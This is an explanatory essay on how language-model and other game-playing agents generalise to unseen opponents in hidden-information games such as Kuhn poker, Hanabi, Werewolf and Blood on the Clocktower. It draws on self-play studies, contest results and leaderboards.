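Neither explanation easily accounts for the gin rummy or Pokémon results. Both are two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and win rate as the natural measure, yet a simple bot beat the gin rummy agents, and trained exploiters beat nearly every Pokémon agent almost every time. The gin rummy networks were small, and the Pokémon agents had to play with many different teams, so more training or stronger regularisation might have helped. Testing this would require training agents for both games the way Ataraxos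 was trained, then repeating the matches.

The guarantee behind self-play also disappears outside two-player zero-sum games, as the Diplomacy results suggest. The techniques that produced Ataraxos also set a record in Hanabi, where two agents using search averaged 24.65 out of 25, but they were playing with copies of themselves. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, one player competes against a team of two. The researchers' agent beat the best earlier bots, which were unfamiliar opponents, but it controlled both members whenever it played as the team, so it never had to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

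## Do language-model agents hold up against new opponents in hidden-information games?

Nobody can list every opponent a language model has trained against, as developers could for the Stratego and Generals.io agents, because a language model is a network that learns to predict huge amounts of text before it plays its first game. That text probably includes the rules of poker, published equilibrium strategies and forum arguments about bluffing. A language model can also write out its reasoning about an opponent before it picks a move. A few extra lines in its prompt, the text that sets up the task, can make a cautious player reckless without changing the network.

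The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, shows how much an agent's performance depends on the code around its model. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 25 teams entered agents built on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only this code, called scaffolding, which keeps notes, does arithmetic and decides what text the model receives. Some of the agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline and others significantly worse.

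### What counts as unseen

An opponent is a model together with its prompt and scaffolding, and changing any of these can produce a new opponent. A workable definition of an unseen opponent is one that took no part in the agent's training on games and whose past play the agent has no record of. This definition leaves out the agent's earlier training on general text, because outsiders rarely know what that text contained.

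Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by inventing games. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used ten games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, including four they invented. Five of the ten have hidden information. They report that asking a language model directly for its next move doesn't work very well in games missing from its training text. They instead have the model read the rules and some records of random play, then write a program that simulates the game and a function that guesses the hidden state. A standard search algorithm then chooses the moves. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of the ten games.

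Facing a new opponent differs from playing a new game, though. Lehrach and colleagues' guessing function searches for hidden states that fit what the agent has observed, and treats all the opponent's legal moves as equally likely. Against the earlier poker opponent who bluffs with a third of its weak hands, a program that ignores the opponent's habits would put the chance of a strong hand after a bet at 50% instead of the correct 75%. Such a program can't carry over wrong assumptions from a training partner or learn anything from how the current opponent bets.

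*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) instead has several models compete against each other for a single prize in a game of alliances and persuasion. Because the challenge comes from the opponents, there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. The study covers 999 games between 49 models. A model may still have been trained on a great deal of text about games of this kind.

### Self-play on small games

Two studies trained language models by self-play and then tested them on games they had not practised. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. Both started from versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, though Liu and colleagues also trained other models. The studies held out different things:

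| Study | Test games | New game? | New opponent? | Scored against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPIRAL* | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Simple Negotiation | No | Yes | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| *SPIRAL* | Snake, Pig Dice, Truth and Deception | Yes | Yes | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| *MARSHAL* | Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em | Yes | Yes | A fixed search program or equilibrium player |
| *MARSHAL* | Simple Hanabi | Yes | No | A copy of itself |

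In *SPIRAL*, one network plays both sides and receives a reward only at the end of the game. Some seats are better than others, so the method keeps a running average $b$ of the results for each game and seat. After a result $R$, it updates

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b,$$

and makes the player's moves more likely if $A$ is positive. Suppose a seat has averaged 0.2 and its player now wins, for a result of 1. The average rises to 0.24 and the moves get credit for 0.76. A loss from the same seat would give −1.14, since a player in a good seat should have done better. Without separate averages, the models' written reasoning shrank to almost nothing during training.

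The table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The base model has only learned to predict text, while the "instruct" model has also learned to follow instructions.

| Game | Base model | Instruct model | Base model after self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
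| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Self-play raised the base model's average from 18.7% to 59.5%, but most of that gain may have little to do with strategy. A player choosing random moves won 24.5% of its tic-tac-toe games and 31.3% of its Kuhn poker games. The base model did worse than that at both, probably because it had trouble giving valid answers. The instruct model, which averaged 57.6%, is a fairer comparison. On the three new games, the self-play model averaged 71.8% and the instruct model 66.1%, a real but modest advantage measured against one opponent.

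Liu and colleagues also trained three "specialists", each on a single game. In Pig Dice, where players decide how long to keep rolling before they bank their points, the specialists each won between 97.6% and 98.8% of games against Gemini. But when they played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7% of games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%. Gemini was evidently so weak at Pig Dice that results against it didn't distinguish good players from bad ones.

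Yuan and colleagues used stronger opponents and based each score on 1,000 games. Their model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em and by 22.9% on Simple Hanabi. In Hanabi the model played with copies of itself, so the result shows that it can handle a harder game but doesn't test it with an unfamiliar partner.

An equilibrium player is an odd test opponent for poker because it doesn't adapt to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. An agent can score highly against it and still be very exploitable.

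The Leduc scores also seem to depend heavily on details of training. *MARSHAL*, like *SPIRAL*, compares each player's results only with those of players in the same seat. Removing this restriction cut the Leduc score of the model trained on Kuhn poker from 63.0 to 28.6, averaged over both seats. But it raised the scores of the models trained on tic-tac-toe (from 43.0 to 50.5) and Hanabi (from 46.2 to 50.4). A thousand games are enough to measure one trained model precisely, but they don't show how much the score would change if the training were repeated.

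### Self-play or a fixed opponent

Both studies conclude that self-play generalises better than training against a fixed opponent. Yuan and colleagues trained separate models on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, either by self-play or against a fixed expert. These are their scores on a normalised scale, again averaged over both seats where the game has them:

| Training | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
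|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, self-play | 53.7 | 38.8 | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe, fixed expert | 65.0 | 46.0 | 13.0 | 41.5 | 12.2 |
| Kuhn poker, self-play | 47.7 | 50.8 | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Kuhn poker, fixed expert | 0 | 45.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that practised tic-tac-toe against an expert became better at tic-tac-toe and worse at Connect Four and Hanabi, as one would expect from overfitting. But it did about as well as the self-play model, or better, in the two poker games. The model that practised Kuhn poker against an expert scored zero in every other game, which Yuan and colleagues call a collapse of strategy. A simpler explanation is that the model no longer produced legal moves in games it hadn't practised, since even poor play normally earns some points in Hanabi.

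These comparisons vary the game much more than the opponent. To find out whether self-play prepares a language model for new poker opponents, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on one poker game and test them against several players that neither had played against before.

Liu and colleagues found that training against random opponents collapsed, while training against fixed models helped at first and then stopped helping. Their stronger evidence that models overfit to fixed opponents is that the self-play model ended up ahead on games and reasoning tests. They also cite one model's win rate against its fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which rose from 0% to 62.5%, while the self-play model kept winning about half its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. These win rates are weaker evidence because ordinary learning would also raise a model's win rate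 against a fixed opponent, and a model would win about half its games against a near-copy whether it was improving slowly or not at all.

### Unfamiliar partners

The Concordia contest tested agents in situations where players can gain by cooperating but may be tempted to put themselves first. Its five text-based games cover friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants playing small games on a reality show. The pub game has hidden information because pubs can close unexpectedly and players have to tell one another.

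Teams could practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new places, times, co-players and numbers of players. As in Melting Pot, the submitted agent was sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority among unfamiliar agents. The leading agents also played one another in a final cross-play round.

The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

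Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios. This looks like overfitting, but the setting and the co-players changed at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar partners alone. The average is also hard to interpret without a best response to compare it with, since some merchants may refuse every reasonable price.

The organisers chose Gemma 2 because it was cheap to run, but the model sometimes produced output unrelated to the game. The results are good evidence about scaffolding around a small model from 2024, but they can't show how current models, which are far more capable, would do.

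### Liars and detectives

More recent models have played one another mostly in games of deception. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), reports the largest published set of matches in *Blood on the Clocktower*, a relative of Werewolf. Each player has a special power and belongs to a good or an evil team. Only the evil players know who is on which team. The group votes each day on whom to execute, and the leader of the evil team, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

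Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games. In each, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, finished first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The Elo formula converts this gap into an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-430/400}} \approx 0.92.$$

Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, adds that OpenAI's models led because they did better in the good role, where they gave less weight to isolated evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were almost equal as liars.

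In one of the more elaborate deceptions, the Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player whose power gives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, because the teammate's power would keep working after its death. The good team executed the teammate. A good player then used a genuine power to confirm that the victim had been evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player at the table. The plan required the model to predict how its opponents would interpret evidence they didn't have yet. Those opponents were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, a different company's model, so the plan didn't rely on the habits of a training partner.

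The design doesn't test cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, because every player's real teammates are copies of itself. It may also give the detectives an unintended clue. If all the good players write like one model and all the evil players like another, a player could in principle identify the evil team by its writing style. It is unclear from Patel's account whether this happened, but Murphy found that models in *Agent Island* favoured players from their own provider, so a model's provider can affect how others treat it. Mixing models within each team would reduce this problem and also test cooperation with unfamiliar teammates.

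The number of games is also small for a ranking. If ten models took part, 386 games would be fewer than nine per pair. A gap of 430 points is too large to be chance, but small gaps between neighbours are weak evidence that one model is better. Clocktower Radio, a separate project with eight-player matches, publishes its margins of error. Its leaderboard lists Kimi K2.6 at 1747 ± 105 from 34 matches and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1743 ± 101 from 26.

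Those two models got nearly equal ratings in different ways. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. MiMo was much better at catching liars than at lying, which a single rating doesn't show. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes mirrored games, in which the two models swap teams so that neither benefits from drawing the easier side more often.

Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, added Werewolf to its Game Arena in early 2026. It was the arena's first team game, according to Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026). An uninformed majority of villagers tries to identify a minority of werewolves who know one another. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on January 22, 2026, but much stronger models have appeared since. The leaderboard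 uses an "equilibrium rating", which, judging by its name, is related to Nash averaging.

Game Arena also held a tournament in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Poker is a useful addition because the models can't use conversation to get out of a bad position. But a poker ranking among similar players may be no indication of how exploitable they are, as the bots from the 2016 poker competition showed.

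A good result in one hidden-information game is also weak evidence about performance in another. *The Better Angels of Our Machines* describes a hobby tournament with 23 models, in which nine different models won the 17 games. GPT-5.5 won at poker, while DeepSeek's v4-flash, a very cheap model, won at Battleship and Mafia. Some of this spread must be luck, since the overall title was decided by one Elo point.

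### A narrow range of opponents

All these leaderboards test cross-play between language models. The models come from different companies, so they vary more than agents trained from different seeds of one algorithm. But they learn from overlapping text by similar methods, and they probably share assumptions about how a liar talks. A scripted player that never explains itself, or a person who has looked for tricks that fool one particular model, would be a less familiar opponent.

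The opponents may also not stay unseen for long. Blanco reports that Patel's project has published 538 games, including every player's full reasoning. If developers train later models on this material, those models will have been exposed to their opponents' private reasoning before they play.

A test can hold the group constant and change one player at a time. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* does this with One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short game with a single night. The researcher swaps the model under test into a baseline group of GPT-5-mini players, who play under pseudonyms. This is close to Melting Pot's visitor mode and makes scores easy to compare, but every score then depends on how GPT-5-mini plays.

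The 2025 thesis *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* compares language models with rule-based players and with records of human games in Secret Hitler, where a minority of "fascists" hide among "liberals". The models were better at talking than at planning. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them an internal memory didn't help, and win rates in the fascist roles fell by up to 23.2%.

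### Attackers and repeated games

A language model's exploitability would be easy to estimate in the smallest games. A single hand of Kuhn poker has only 12 information states. A researcher could put each one to the model 200 times, for 2,400 queries in total, record how often it bets, calls or folds, and calculate the exact best response to those frequencies. If the model bluffs a third of the time in some situation, 200 answers would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The result would apply only to that model with that prompt. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both trained on Kuhn poker, but they judged their models by results against chosen opponents.

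The closest these studies come to a trained attacker is the model that Liu and colleagues trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It lost or drew every game at step 16, won 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, its average score at step 384 was at least 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 per game, even if it lost every game it didn't win. If it played each seat equally often, Flash-Lite's average exploitability in those games must be at least 0.25. The attack took a small model and fewer than 400 training steps. But Flash-Lite was a cheap model, and Liu and colleagues were studying how to train reasoning, so they didn't examine what Flash-Lite's weaknesses were or whether other models shared them.

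Reasoning in words ought to help most in repeated play against one opponent. In the repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark, the language model Chinchilla beat the contest bots on average, which it could do only by detecting patterns in their play, but it was easier to exploit than the best bots.

A passage of reasoning from *SPIRAL* shows how such adaptation can go wrong. After two rounds of Kuhn poker in which its opponent held the king and won, the model concludes that the opponent probably has strong cards or bluffs consistently, and considers betting its jack to exploit this. But the cards are dealt at random, so an opponent gets the king twice in a row one time in nine, and this has no bearing on the next deal. Winning with a king isn't evidence of bluffing either. *SPIRAL* lists the passage as an example of pattern recognition, but the pattern came from the random deal rather than the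 opponent's play.
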